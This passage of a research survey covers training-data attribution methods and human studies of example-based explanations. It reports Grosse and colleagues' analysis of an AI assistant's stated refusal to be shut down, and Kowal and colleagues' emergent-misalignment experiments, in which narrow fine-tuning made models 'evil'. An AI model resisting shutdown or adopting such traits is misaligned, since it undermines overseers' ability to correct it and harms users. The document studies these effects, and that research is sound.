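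The problem is harder with language models, because two long passages can share a topic, a style, a sentence structure or a single phrase, and a score for the whole passage doesn't show which of these mattered.

### Early readings of influential passages

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues looked for the pretraining passages that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down, in which it said it enjoyed living and learning and wanted to continue. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the exchange but had little to do with its meaning. One, about an Israeli coalition government, contained the words "continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared few words with it. The first came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer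 seems lonely and asks the crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert.

Grosse and colleagues saw a common theme in these passages, the wish to keep living or operating. They concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly, and that this kind of role-playing comes from imitating similar behaviour in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning.

They checked their scores against the PBRF, which describes a model that stays close to its current outputs, but did not examine how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. They also found that influence was spread over many passages, so a theme in the first few accounts for only part of the total. The theme is their interpretation, and the first two passages are also both suspenseful fiction. The passages' scores would be the same whether the model had picked up the theme or the genre. The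 method can also score individual words, which narrows the possibilities but doesn't settle which one the model picked up.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues tested their interpretation in more ways in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They ranked 5 million pretraining passages by influence on two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. They then searched the top 500 passages for each question using keywords, a larger language model and their own reading.

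For the model with 7 billion parameters, the answer appeared in the top 500 passages for 55% of the factual questions, and for the model with 35 billion, 30%. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Some of the missing answers were in the data but ranked lower. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found passages outside the top 500 that contained answers to individual steps. Explanations of the method did rank highly. For questions about the slope of a line, a formula or computer code for calculating slopes appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures and were not retrieving stored answers.

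Passages that scored highly for one slope question also tended to score highly for another. To check whether similar wording explained this, the researchers repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. Some of the original correlation seemed to come from how the models formatted their steps. In a separate test, removing influential examples from fine-tuning data and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing random examples did. That test supports the scores, but it doesn't show that the slope passages in the pretraining data taught the models to calculate slopes.

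In the same study, code was overrepresented both among the passages that most raised the likelihood of the mathematical answers and among those that most lowered it. A reader who saw only the top of the ranking might wrongly conclude that code simply helps.

### Training with and without the property

A more direct test is to remove the property from the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for four features of English grammar and for facts about the world, in three steps:

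1. They separated the training sentences that had the property from the rest.
2. They trained one GPT-2-type model on all the sentences and another without the ones that had the property. They kept a test sentence only if the first model preferred it to every incorrect version and the second did not, which suggests that the first model had learned the property from the removed sentences.
3. They ranked about 5 million training sentences by their influence on each test sentence and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

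The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The second step worked well for some of the grammar. With the largest training set, the full model chose correctly between sentences like "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore" 86% of the time. Without the relevant sentences, accuracy fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

To rank the training sentences, the researchers used the difference between two influence scores:

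contrast = influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect sentence

For example, a training sentence about an injured boy may help the model predict both "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Subtracting the training sentence's score for one prediction from its score for the other removes most of this shared effect and leaves its effect on the choice of pronoun.

For the models with the most training data, the table shows the highest share of the top ten that any of the three approximations reached. The facts have two rows because the researchers also trained a model on Wikipedia.

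| Property | Correct sentence | Incorrect version | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars. | There are all cars. | 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | Up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore. | I'm playing anymore. | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself. | The boy hurt herself. | 30% |
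| Facts, general collection of texts | Paris is in France. | Paris is in Germany. | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is in France. | Paris is in Germany. | 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar did best on facts. GradSim, which ignores curvature, was consistently the weakest. Even the low figures for facts are probably far better than chance, since few of the 5 million sentences would name both Paris and France. But a reader who assumed all ten sentences stated the fact would be wrong about most of them.

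A reader also rarely has an incorrect sentence to compare with the correct one, so that the influence on the first can be subtracted from the influence on the second. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave fairly similar results for "there", questions and facts, but the subtraction was essential for reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore".

Many of the grammar sentences that lacked the property were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it links "boy" to a masculine pronoun, which could help a model choose "himself". So the top-ranked examples can be relevant even when the most obvious description of them is wrong.

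### Why so many sentences name only half of a fact

For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named just one of the fact's two entities, such as Paris without France, and only 19% named both. Some 22% of the sentences, most of which also fell into these groups, had no full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this pattern to their scaling of every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Other sentences stated the relation for a different entity, such as Germany's capital when the question was about France's.

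These sentences may be errors in the ranking, or they may have helped the model answer. A model that often reads "Paris" could favour it as an answer without learning what Paris is the capital of. For this reason, the researchers consider the high share of single names partly reasonable.

Their experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. To remove the evidence for a fact, they deleted every sentence that named both entities, as well as sentences that named only one if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. But in the top ten, they counted only sentences with both names as having the property. Some of the apparent misses may therefore be sentences they had deleted as possible sources of the fact.

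Many of the correct answers didn't depend on sentences with both names. The Wikipedia training data had at least ten such sentences for each of 3,221 facts, and the full model answered correctly on 20.5% of these facts, or about 660. The filtered model got 261 of those wrong, so it still got about 400 right. It may have relied on how common each answer was, on related facts or on mentions that the filter missed.

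The filtered model also learned about 160 facts that the full model got wrong. The researchers suggest that removing sentences about one fact can help with another. With less text about Warsaw, for instance, Warsaw no longer competes with Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. The gains could also be due to chance, because they trained each model with only one random seed. If so, some of the 261 losses could be due to chance too, and the test would have no source to find for those. All the models are also small and share one architecture, so larger models may show different proportions.

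### Text that states a fact and text that moved the model

BM25, a search method based on word overlap, is often better than attribution methods at finding text that states a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues report that when Ekin Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a language model in 2022 on facts it didn't already know, BM25 found the relevant training examples more reliably than TracIn. In 2025, Tyler Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar, the attribution method they developed, also did worse than BM25 at retrieving text that supports a fact.

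Yu and colleagues also cite a benchmark by Cathy Jiao and colleagues on which BM25 trailed influence methods. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, BM25 found reflexive pronouns perfectly and matched the best influence method on questions, but did worse on everything else. This is partly because the researchers ranked examples by their score for a correct sentence minus their score for an incorrect one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ in a single word, so subtracting the BM25 scores leaves only "France" and "Germany". A sentence that mentions France without Paris then scores about as well as one that names both. BM25 improved considerably when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone. The subtraction probably also explains its perfect result on reflexives, where the only word that differs is the pronoun.

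The dispute comes partly from confusing whether a text states a fact with whether training on it changed the model's answer. A text states a fact if a person could learn the fact by reading it, which we can judge without any model. Testing whether the text changed the model's answer requires retraining. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would give the same ranking for a model that had never seen the documents.

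A passage can state a fact without influencing the model's prediction, for example because the model had already learned the fact elsewhere. Word order can also matter. In Grosse and colleagues' experiments, a passage had a significant influence only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the reply. Reversing the key phrases reduced the influence almost to zero. BM25 ignores word order, so it would give both versions the same score. A passage can also influence the prediction without stating the answer, as the slope formulas probably did in Ruis and colleagues' study.

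This distinction doesn't explain every failure of influence methods. In Yu and colleagues' tests with invented facts, the model could have learned a fact only from the documents that stated it. In one version, the researchers added an equal number of distractors, which copied the format of the test questions but described an irrelevant function. TRAK then found almost none of the right documents, and EK-FAC found fewer than before. In another task, the model learned invented rules for sorting objects, such as sending stalled vehicles to a particular queue. No gradient-based method found more than 32% of the right documents.

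BM25 did well throughout, but the benchmark favoured it. The invented functions had unique names and each rule had its own set of words, so matching words easily found the right documents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for data sets in which word overlap is a less reliable shortcut.

### Different methods, different lists

The property a reader notices also depends on which attribution method produced the list. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models and five fine-tuning tasks. The methods used loss gradients, the model's internal states, text representations from a separate model, or word overlap. For each combination of model and task, the paper compared the methods' scores for 1,000 random training documents.

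Rankings from different groups of methods were only weakly related, and the correlation between gradients and separate text representations was negligible. This was broadly true across models and tasks. Two methods can therefore give a reader largely different documents for the same output.

Even within the gradient group, plain gradient similarity and a version with a curvature correction had almost no overall rank correlation. This is much less agreement than Pezeshkpour and colleagues found with BERT. Yet Schoenegger and Roth could often use one method's scores to predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. They suggest the methods agree on the relative importance of documents, and that this may explain why methods with different rankings perform similarly in applications.

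That prediction test can succeed even when the two methods rank documents in opposite orders. For each query, it fits a single weight to the difference between two documents' scores, so it can only keep the first method's order or reverse it. If predictions are accurate but the average correlation is near zero, the two methods probably ranked the documents in roughly opposite orders for some queries. One method could then list a document as helpful while the other lists it as harmful.

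The researchers also compared 60 pairs of short lists by hand, where each pair showed the documents that two methods placed closest to the same example. On mathematics and code, methods that agreed tended to group documents with a similar structure, such as the same way of breaking down a problem. Word overlap often matched documents that shared a prompt template. Several methods placed refusals of unsafe requests next to answers about the date when the model's knowledge ends. The two topics are unrelated, but in both cases the assistant responds without solving a task. A person looking for a shared topic would miss this connection. The study doesn't establish which lists are correct, because it measures agreement between methods without retraining the model.

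### The score depends on the behaviour chosen

An influence score also depends on the label we use to compute the query's loss. So far, we have used the correct label, 0.5. The table shows the results in the nine-point example when we use other labels for the query without changing the trained model.

| Label used for the query | Query's error | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (0, 1) | Score of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
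| 0.5, the correct label | 0.5 | +0.469 | −0.094 | −1.5 |
| 1, the model's own prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.938 | +0.188 | +3 |

When the label is the model's own prediction, the squared loss on the query is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so every score is zero. The training examples may still have affected the prediction, but a tiny change in the weights in either direction barely changes the loss. With a label of 2, D becomes the most helpful example because it pushes the prediction up. A reader who sees D at the top of a list marked "helpful" therefore needs to know which label was used to compute the scores.

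Language models usually have a milder form of the same problem. The query is often the model's own reply, and the standard loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next token. Its gradient is zero only if the model is completely certain, but it shrinks as p approaches 1. Yu and colleagues replace it with negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length:

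gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, its cross-entropy gradient is a hundredth as long as its log-odds gradient. Log-odds also replaces cross-entropy for the training documents. The tokens that state a fact in those documents may be the ones the model now predicts confidently, so cross-entropy gives them little weight.

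Yu and colleagues also found that averaging over a whole document hides the few tokens that matter, so they tried keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. For one model trained with distractors, they used the plain gradient dot product to look for the 50 documents that taught each fact.

| How the documents were scored | Share of the right documents found |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, all tokens | 1% |
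| Cross-entropy, top ten tokens | 30% |
| Negative log-odds, all tokens | 35% |
| Negative log-odds, top ten tokens | 100% |

With both changes, the share found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods and all the data sets. In one sorting-rule document, cross-entropy gave the most weight to the names of the objects, while log-odds gave it to the words that stated the outcome. The document rose from 1,499th out of 1,500, where a reader would almost certainly never have seen it, to 12th.

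Finding the right documents doesn't show that they affected the model, and training had used cross-entropy rather than log-odds. Yu and colleagues therefore removed the top-ranked documents from a different fact-tracing data set and retrained the model. When TRAK used log-odds, the largest removal lowered factual accuracy by 40%, compared with 8% under its usual scoring. With both changes, the drop for EK-FAC rose from 30% to 46%. These results are averages over eight retraining runs, so they are good evidence that the new scores identify groups of documents that affect the model more.

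### Attributing a concept instead of a reply

A reader may want to know where a model's trait, such as cruelty or flattery, came from, rather than why the model produced particular words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that a single reply represents such a trait poorly because it also contains incidental details.

Their method uses activations, the numbers that a layer of the network produces for an input. A concept corresponds to a direction v in these numbers, which researchers can find with a simple classifier trained to recognise the concept. Multiplying v by the activations a(x) and adding up the products gives the concept's strength, v · a(x), for an input x. Concept Influence puts the gradient of this strength in place of the gradient of the query's loss:

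concept score = (gradient of v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

The nine-point model gives a small version of this. For the input (1, 1), let the activations be w₁ × 1 and w₂ × 1, and let v be (1, −1). The concept's strength is w₁ − w₂, which measures how much more the model relies on the first feature than on the second. Its gradient is (1, −1), and multiplying that by the inverse Hessian gives (2.25, −2.25). The concept score is +1.125 for each example at (1, 0), −1.125 for each example at (0, 1), and 0 for D. A positive score means that extra weight on the example would lower the concept's strength. D is the most influential example for the query's loss, but it has no effect on this concept because it pulls both weights up equally.

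Concept Influence takes about as long to compute as ordinary influence. Kowal and colleagues derive two faster methods by leaving out the Hessian and then simplifying the calculation of how a change in the model's parameters affects its activations. They timed all four methods on 1,000 training examples, not counting the time to estimate the Hessian.

| Method | What it measures for each training example | Time |
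|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Estimated effect on the loss for a chosen reply | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect on the strength of the concept | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | How much more strongly the training answer activates the concept than the model's own answer to the same prompt | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | How strongly the training example activates the concept | 57 seconds |

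The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Kowal and colleagues used four data sets of extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and math mistakes. Half the examples in each data set were normal. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the model, and had another language model rate its replies for "evil" from 0 to 100.

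Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the model's "evil" rating, and on all four data sets the drop was larger with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on all of them. For insecure code, the rating was near 1 with the full data set and about ten times as high with the selected examples.

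The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so a search for evil-looking text can miss it even if training on it makes the model worse.

In one comparison, a model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, with odd remarks about identity checks and free-speech law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training examples by features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. The examples found by ordinary influence fell under features labelled as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Those found by Concept Influence fell under features about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. They report that the top feature for Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times higher than the top feature for ordinary influence, but the ratio means little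 because the first score measures an effect on a concept and the second an effect on a loss.

The results were less clear on a real collection of human-written conversations, of which about 2–3% were toxic. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result, so searching for text that carried the trait worked better here than estimating which text had caused it. When the model was fine-tuned on only the 5% of examples the filter ranked safest, it still scored 67, and its "evil" rating was 0.8.

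A user who asks for examples related to "evil" will tend to get sinister ones, so their common theme partly reflects the user's choice of concept. The retraining experiments show that these examples strengthened the trait across a set of test questions, but not that the trait, rather than something else in the training data, produced a particular reply.

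## Do people understand or decide better when shown training examples?

A reader can misjudge what a list of training examples has in common and still say that the list helped. Experiments with people measure several kinds of help, and the same list can do well on one and badly on another. Four outcomes matter here:

- **Liking:** people say that the explanation is clear or useful, or that they trust the model.
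- **Prediction:** people can predict what the model will output for new inputs. Researchers call this simulatability.
- **Appropriate reliance:** people accept the model's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.
- **Fault-finding:** people identify mislabelled examples, misleading patterns or gaps in the training data.

In the nine-point example, training examples that help someone find the correct answer can mislead them about what the model predicts. Suppose we show a person the query and its four nearest neighbours, all at (1, 0) with the label 0.5. If we ask for the correct answer, they will say 0.5 and reject the model's prediction of 1. If we ask what the model predicts, they will probably also say 0.5, which is wrong. They have no reason to suspect D. If we show them D instead, they may notice its odd label, but they learn nothing about the correct answer.

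Researchers test explanations on people less often than they score them by computer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* defines utility as whether an explanation helps users achieve a goal, and distinguishes it from plausibility and faithfulness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence that explanations help users as mixed, and examines whether more correct feature explanations improve human understanding.

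### What people say about the explanations

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, 2019) tested two kinds of examples on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where a neural network tries to guess what people are drawing. When the network failed, some users saw normative examples, which were training drawings of the object they had tried to draw. Others saw comparative examples, which were training drawings that resembled theirs but showed other objects.

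Users who saw normative examples felt that they understood the system better and rated its capability higher. Comparative examples did not always improve users' opinions of the system, possibly because they sometimes exposed the network's limitations. Yet comparative examples give more information about the mistake, since they show what the network confused the drawing with. Developers who tune a method to raise these ratings could therefore hide faults. The experiment measured what users thought of the system and did not test whether they could predict its next guess.

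The user study for AIDE, which selects influential examples that support or oppose a prediction, also relied on ratings. Nematov and colleagues recruited 33 unpaid volunteers, ranging from professors to master's students, and showed them explanations for one correct, one wrong and one ambiguous prediction. According to the paper's detailed counts, 31 of the 33 agreed that the explanation of the correct prediction helped them understand it, compared with 26 for the wrong prediction and 24 for the ambiguous one.

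So the volunteers found the explanations least helpful where a reader would need them most. Between 80% and 100% agreed that AIDE's supporting examples helped, depending on their expertise and the prediction, compared with 60–80% for the opposing examples. Almost all of them (32 of 33) agreed that contrasting groups of images improved their understanding.

Participants in the study did not have to predict an output, make a decision or find a fault, and they saw only one kind of explanation. Nematov and colleagues left out rival methods because participants might have guessed which one the researchers preferred. They acknowledge that a larger study with a control group would give stronger evidence.

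*Effects of influence on user trust in predictive decision making* (2019) reports an earlier experiment with influence scores. It treats training examples as facts that users can check before they accept a prediction, and compares examples with high and low influence. Showing the influences raised users' trust only when the examples were highly influential and the model performed well. This is more encouraging than a general rise in trust, because users did not become more confident in the weaker model.

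Trust is a feeling about the model and may not match what a person does. *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, a companion paper by Zhou, Hu and colleagues, looked for signs of trust in skin conductance and blood flow. These signals avoid some of the problems with questionnaires, but they can't show whether the trust was deserved.

### Examples that excuse mistakes

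Similar examples can change how people judge a model's errors. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*. They used a twin system, in which a case-based system finds the training cases that the network treats as most similar to the one being classified. In three experiments, participants judged right and wrong classifications with or without these examples. They saw error rates from 3% to 60% and answered questions about both single classifications and the system as a whole.

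The examples affected only how people saw the errors. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), from the same research group, reports two experiments with 349 people, in which those who saw the examples considered the misclassifications more correct. Trust depended on the error rate instead. Once the classifier made more than about one error in 25, people trusted it less and rated it less correct and less reasonable. The two papers may describe some of the same experiments, so they may not be independent evidence.

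The handwritten 6 that a network read as a 0 shows how this can happen. Its nearest training images are zeros that look like sixes. A developer can learn from them that the training data contain confusing cases, but for someone deciding whether to accept the answer "0", they are a reason to accept a wrong answer.

Prototypes can have a similar effect. In 2022, Sunnie Kim and colleagues introduced HIVE, a framework for testing visual explanations on people. With nearly 1,000 participants, they tested two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and two methods that highlight parts of the image. Across the methods, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing.

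In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to choose the correct one. They were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the explanations gave some indication of the right answer but not a reliable one. Participants' judgments of which image patches were similar also differed from the prototype networks' measures of similarity. This supports Hoffmann and colleagues' objection that closeness inside a network may not match the similarity people see.

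Participants preferred a model with explanations, even though the explanations often failed to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. To choose a model without explanations, they wanted it to be several percentage points more accurate.

### Can people predict the model?

A person who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do next. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) used this test to compare explanations by rules with explanations by examples. Participants used a system that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. A rule stated the condition that had decided the advice, while an example described a past situation in which the same advice had turned out to be right or wrong.

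People who saw rules were better at identifying the factor that had decided the advice. Neither rules nor examples taught people to predict the system's advice in new situations, and neither improved their decisions compared with no explanation. Both persuaded people to follow the advice even when it was incorrect, which was the only clear effect of examples.

Unsurprisingly, readers learn little from single examples about how a model behaves on other inputs. In the nine-point example, a training example at (1, 0) with the label 0.5 doesn't reveal either of the model's weights, because the model doesn't predict 0.5 there. A reader would learn more from a few inputs paired with the model's predictions, such as 1 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), which determine both weights exactly. Lists of training examples usually show each example's recorded label but not the model's prediction.

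Van der Waa and colleagues used past situations as examples, rather than examples with high influence scores. A list of influential examples could work better or worse, because it includes cases such as D that shaped the model's behaviour but leaves the reader to work out how.

### Relying on the model only when it is right

A trial that measures only the overall accuracy of people's decisions can miss a decline in their judgement. Suppose a model is right 80 times out of 100 on a task with two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong output chooses the right answer.

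| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 |
| With examples | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 82 |

People make slightly better decisions with the examples, but they catch only 6 of the model's 20 errors, compared with 12 without the examples. If the model later became less accurate, the examples would make their decisions worse. Researchers therefore need to report separately how often people accept the model's correct predictions and how often they accept its wrong ones.

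Some studies of similar examples have had better results than van der Waa and colleagues did. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, tested a classifier's recommendations on 33 people. They showed the examples as images or as charts of their features, arranged in a grid, a tree or a graph. People who had the classifier and its explanations made much better decisions than people or the classifier did alone. The display mattered too, and explanations that were hard to understand could lead to inappropriate trust.

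In 2023, Valerie Chen and colleagues compared feature explanations with examples on two prediction tasks. They asked participants to think aloud, which let the researchers follow how people combined the explanations with their own intuition. Feature explanations did not improve decisions, and they made people more likely to accept the model's wrong predictions. People given examples made better decisions than people given feature explanations, and better decisions than either people or the model alone.

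*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) tested nearest neighbours on a medical task. Its interface shows an electrocardiogram beat, the beat's nearest neighbours and a summary of their labels. An editor lets the user alter the beat and see how the model's output changes. Fourteen physicians could relate the model's uncertainty to medical factors better with this interface than with one that showed feature importance. Because the interface combined neighbours with an editor, the improvement can't be attributed to the neighbours alone.

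In these tasks, nearest neighbours have an advantage over influential examples because the neighbours' labels are evidence about the correct answer, whatever the model does. If a model predicts one diagnosis but most similar patients had another, the doctor has a reason to doubt the prediction.

Treating influential examples as precedents can mislead a reader. D has the largest influence score and a label of 4, so someone who took it as a precedent would raise an estimate that is already too high. Influential examples can also support a correct prediction while belonging to another class, as with the dog that helped a network recognise a fish. A doctor who expects relevant precedents could see that mismatch as a warning. Good results with neighbours therefore give little reason to expect the same from influence rankings.

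### Checking labels

Influence scores have the most evidence for their use in finding faults, but much of that evidence comes from simulated users. In 2017, Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of the emails in a spam data set. They then simulated a person who checks the emails in order of each email's influence on its own loss and corrects every flipped label. Garima and colleagues later ranked images the same way.

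The simulated person could repair the data after checking fewer emails in order of influence than in order of loss. Both orders beat random checking. Ranking by loss is the more important comparison because finding each example's loss takes very little computation once a model is trained. An influence ranking has to beat it by enough to justify the extra computation.

The nine-point example shows how the two rankings differ. Suppose someone types 3.5 instead of 0.5 as the label of one example at (1, 0). Training then gives weights of 1.625 and 0.875. In a linear model, an example's influence on its own loss is its squared error times a number that depends on its input. This number is 3 for D and 1.875 for the other eight examples.

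| Example | Error | Loss | Influence on its own loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped example at (1, 0) | −1.875 | 1.76 | 6.59 |
| D | −1.5 | 1.13 | 6.75 |
| Other three at (1, 0) | 1.125 | 0.63 | 2.37 |
| Four at (0, 1) | 0.375 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

Ranking by loss puts the typing error first, while ranking by influence puts D narrowly first because its input is unusual. Giving unusual inputs extra weight is useful when such an example has pulled the model towards the example's wrong label, because this lowers the example's loss and makes the error harder to see. The extra weight wastes a check when the unusual example is correct.

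The simulated person in Koh and Liang's experiment immediately recognises every wrong label, but real checkers make mistakes and disagree about ambiguous cases. Real labelling errors also aren't random. Annotators tend to confuse cases that look alike, and a model may learn a repeated error as if it were a rule, in which case each mislabelled example fits well and has a small loss and a small influence score. Garima and colleagues used errors closer to real ones in their CIFAR-10 test, changing each chosen label to the wrong class that a trained model scored highest, but that test didn't involve people either.

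Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues asked nine graduate students to find planted artifacts, a related task. The students rarely succeeded until a method marked the important words in the training examples. Nine students are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that readers may need more help than a ranking of training examples provides.

### What developers ask for

For their 2024 needs study, Nguyen and colleagues interviewed ten potential users between June and September 2023 to find out what they wanted. All ten worked with machine learning, in areas such as health, human resources and autonomous vehicles, and none had heard of training-data attribution.

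*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper, covers the same interviews. Both papers have the same table of participants, dates and figures for agreement between the two researchers who analysed the transcripts, so together they give evidence from only ten people.

The interviews separated developers from people who only use a model's outputs. For developers, training data was the most important thing they could change, and bad data often caused faults. They mentioned missing entries, wrong labels, outdated records and measurements on the wrong scale. One suggested that attribution could save time by pointing to faulty data.

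The other users were less interested in training data. They mainly struggled to know when to trust a system. A doctor wanted to see cases similar to the patient's, which a nearest-neighbour search would supply. But the doctor said there would hardly be time to read explanations, and called a back-and-forth exchange with the system "absolutely unrealistic". Two people who used a chatbot in human resources had not known what data it was trained on. One of them hoped examples could show staff how to ask it better questions.

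The researchers then surveyed 31 model developers in mid-2024. Each worked through two imaginary cases in which a model had made a mistake, one with a bird classifier and one with a credit-scoring model. A mock debugging tool could show the effect of removing training examples, changing their labels or giving them ten times the weight. Participants also chose how to measure the effect and how many examples to see, from one to ten.

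| Choice | Option | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | More weight | 39% |
| | Removal | 38% |
| | Label change | 23% |
| Measure | Loss | 48% |
| | Probability of the predicted class | 26% |
| | Probability of the correct class | 26% |
| Number of examples | Ten | 64% |
| | Five | 16% |
| | Any other number | 20% |

Nguyen and colleagues found a significant preference for groups of ten examples, but not for any particular action or measure. Nobody chose a single example, although most attribution research studies how removing one example affects the loss.

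Participants could choose ten at most, so some may have wanted more. A survey this small can also easily miss a real preference. The paper reports no significant result in the bird case, but 18 of 30 answers were for loss, and a standard chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.003 before any correction for multiple tests. Developers may well prefer loss for tasks with many classes. Some said that loss takes all the classes into account, while others found probabilities easier to understand when there were only two.

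Participants' written answers explain much of the variety. Those who thought the training images lacked diversity wanted to collect more, and those who suspected wrong labels wanted to correct them. Participants chose groups of examples because seeing several gave them a better overview of the error and let them check their own theory of it. Some also wanted to know whether a change to the data would affect the model elsewhere, which an influence score for one query doesn't measure.

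The survey recorded preferences in a mock-up and didn't test whether anyone repaired a model faster. Developers may prefer ten examples but find the fault just as well with three. Nguyen and colleagues also recruited partly through their own contacts.

### Language models in place of human readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model, called the simulator, in place of human participants. The simulator receives the explanations and predicts what the model being explained will output for new texts. The researchers count the explanations as useful if they make these predictions more accurate.

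Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) that simulators can score well without using the explanations. They repeated an earlier evaluation of this kind and extended it to three types of explanation: concepts from inside the model, words highlighted by importance, and written reasons. They did not test lists of training examples. In each test, the explained model had classified half of the texts correctly and half incorrectly.

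A simulator that ignored the explained model and always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, simulators scored more than 0.7 on several data sets, which requires matching at least 40% of the explained model's errors. They can do this because two language models often make the same mistakes on the same texts.

Explanations added little to this. The gains were small with three of the four simulators, and the pattern reversed with the fourth. Very different explanations could also get the same score. On short biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods both averaged 0.712, though one linked the class "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry" and the other gave "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against that class. Explanations helped more on a task with easily confused emotions, such as anger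 and annoyance, which the simulators couldn't classify so easily themselves.

An obvious fix is to hide the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0" and the simulator has to learn what each class means. Poché and colleagues showed a flaw in this fix by adding an explanation that consists only of the predicted class's name. It contains no information about how the explained model works, but the simulator can learn from it that Class_0 means "surgeon". This explanation scored higher than every real explanation of the same type.

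Training examples would probably raise the same problem. A simulator that sees three biographies of surgeons under "Class_0" can work out what the label means, whether the biographies were selected by an influence function or at random. Comparing them with random examples from the same class would reveal this problem.

Poché and colleagues don't claim that simulators never use explanations. Their simulators had at most about 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so stronger models might behave differently. They recommend using more cases where the explained model is wrong, tasks that the simulator can't already solve, several simulators, and a control explanation that only leaks the labels.

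People can take the same shortcut, since someone who recognises a husky can often guess a good classifier's answer without looking at the explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment on saliency maps with 1,150 people that guarded against this by including, where prior knowledge could help, as many images the classifier got wrong as images it got right. Participants studied five images in each of three sessions, then predicted the classifier's output for seven new ones. The experiment compared a group that saw explanations with two other conditions, one of which checked whether explanations merely made people pay more attention.

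### What a trial of influence scores would need

Trials with people have covered several kinds of examples, but the ones that used influence scores measured only some of the four outcomes.

| Kind of example | Trials | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | Kenny and colleagues; Yang and colleagues; Suresh and colleagues; Valerie Chen and colleagues | Judgements of errors, trust, reasoning about uncertainty, decisions |
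| Examples of the intended drawing or of similar ones | Cai and colleagues | Opinions of the system |
| Past situations | van der Waa and colleagues | Prediction, decisions, persuasion |
| Prototypes inside a network | Sunnie Kim and colleagues | Confidence, telling right outputs from wrong ones |
| Influential examples | *Effects of influence on user trust in predictive decision making*; Zhou and colleagues; Nematov and colleagues; Pezeshkpour and colleagues | Trust, ratings, finding planted artifacts |

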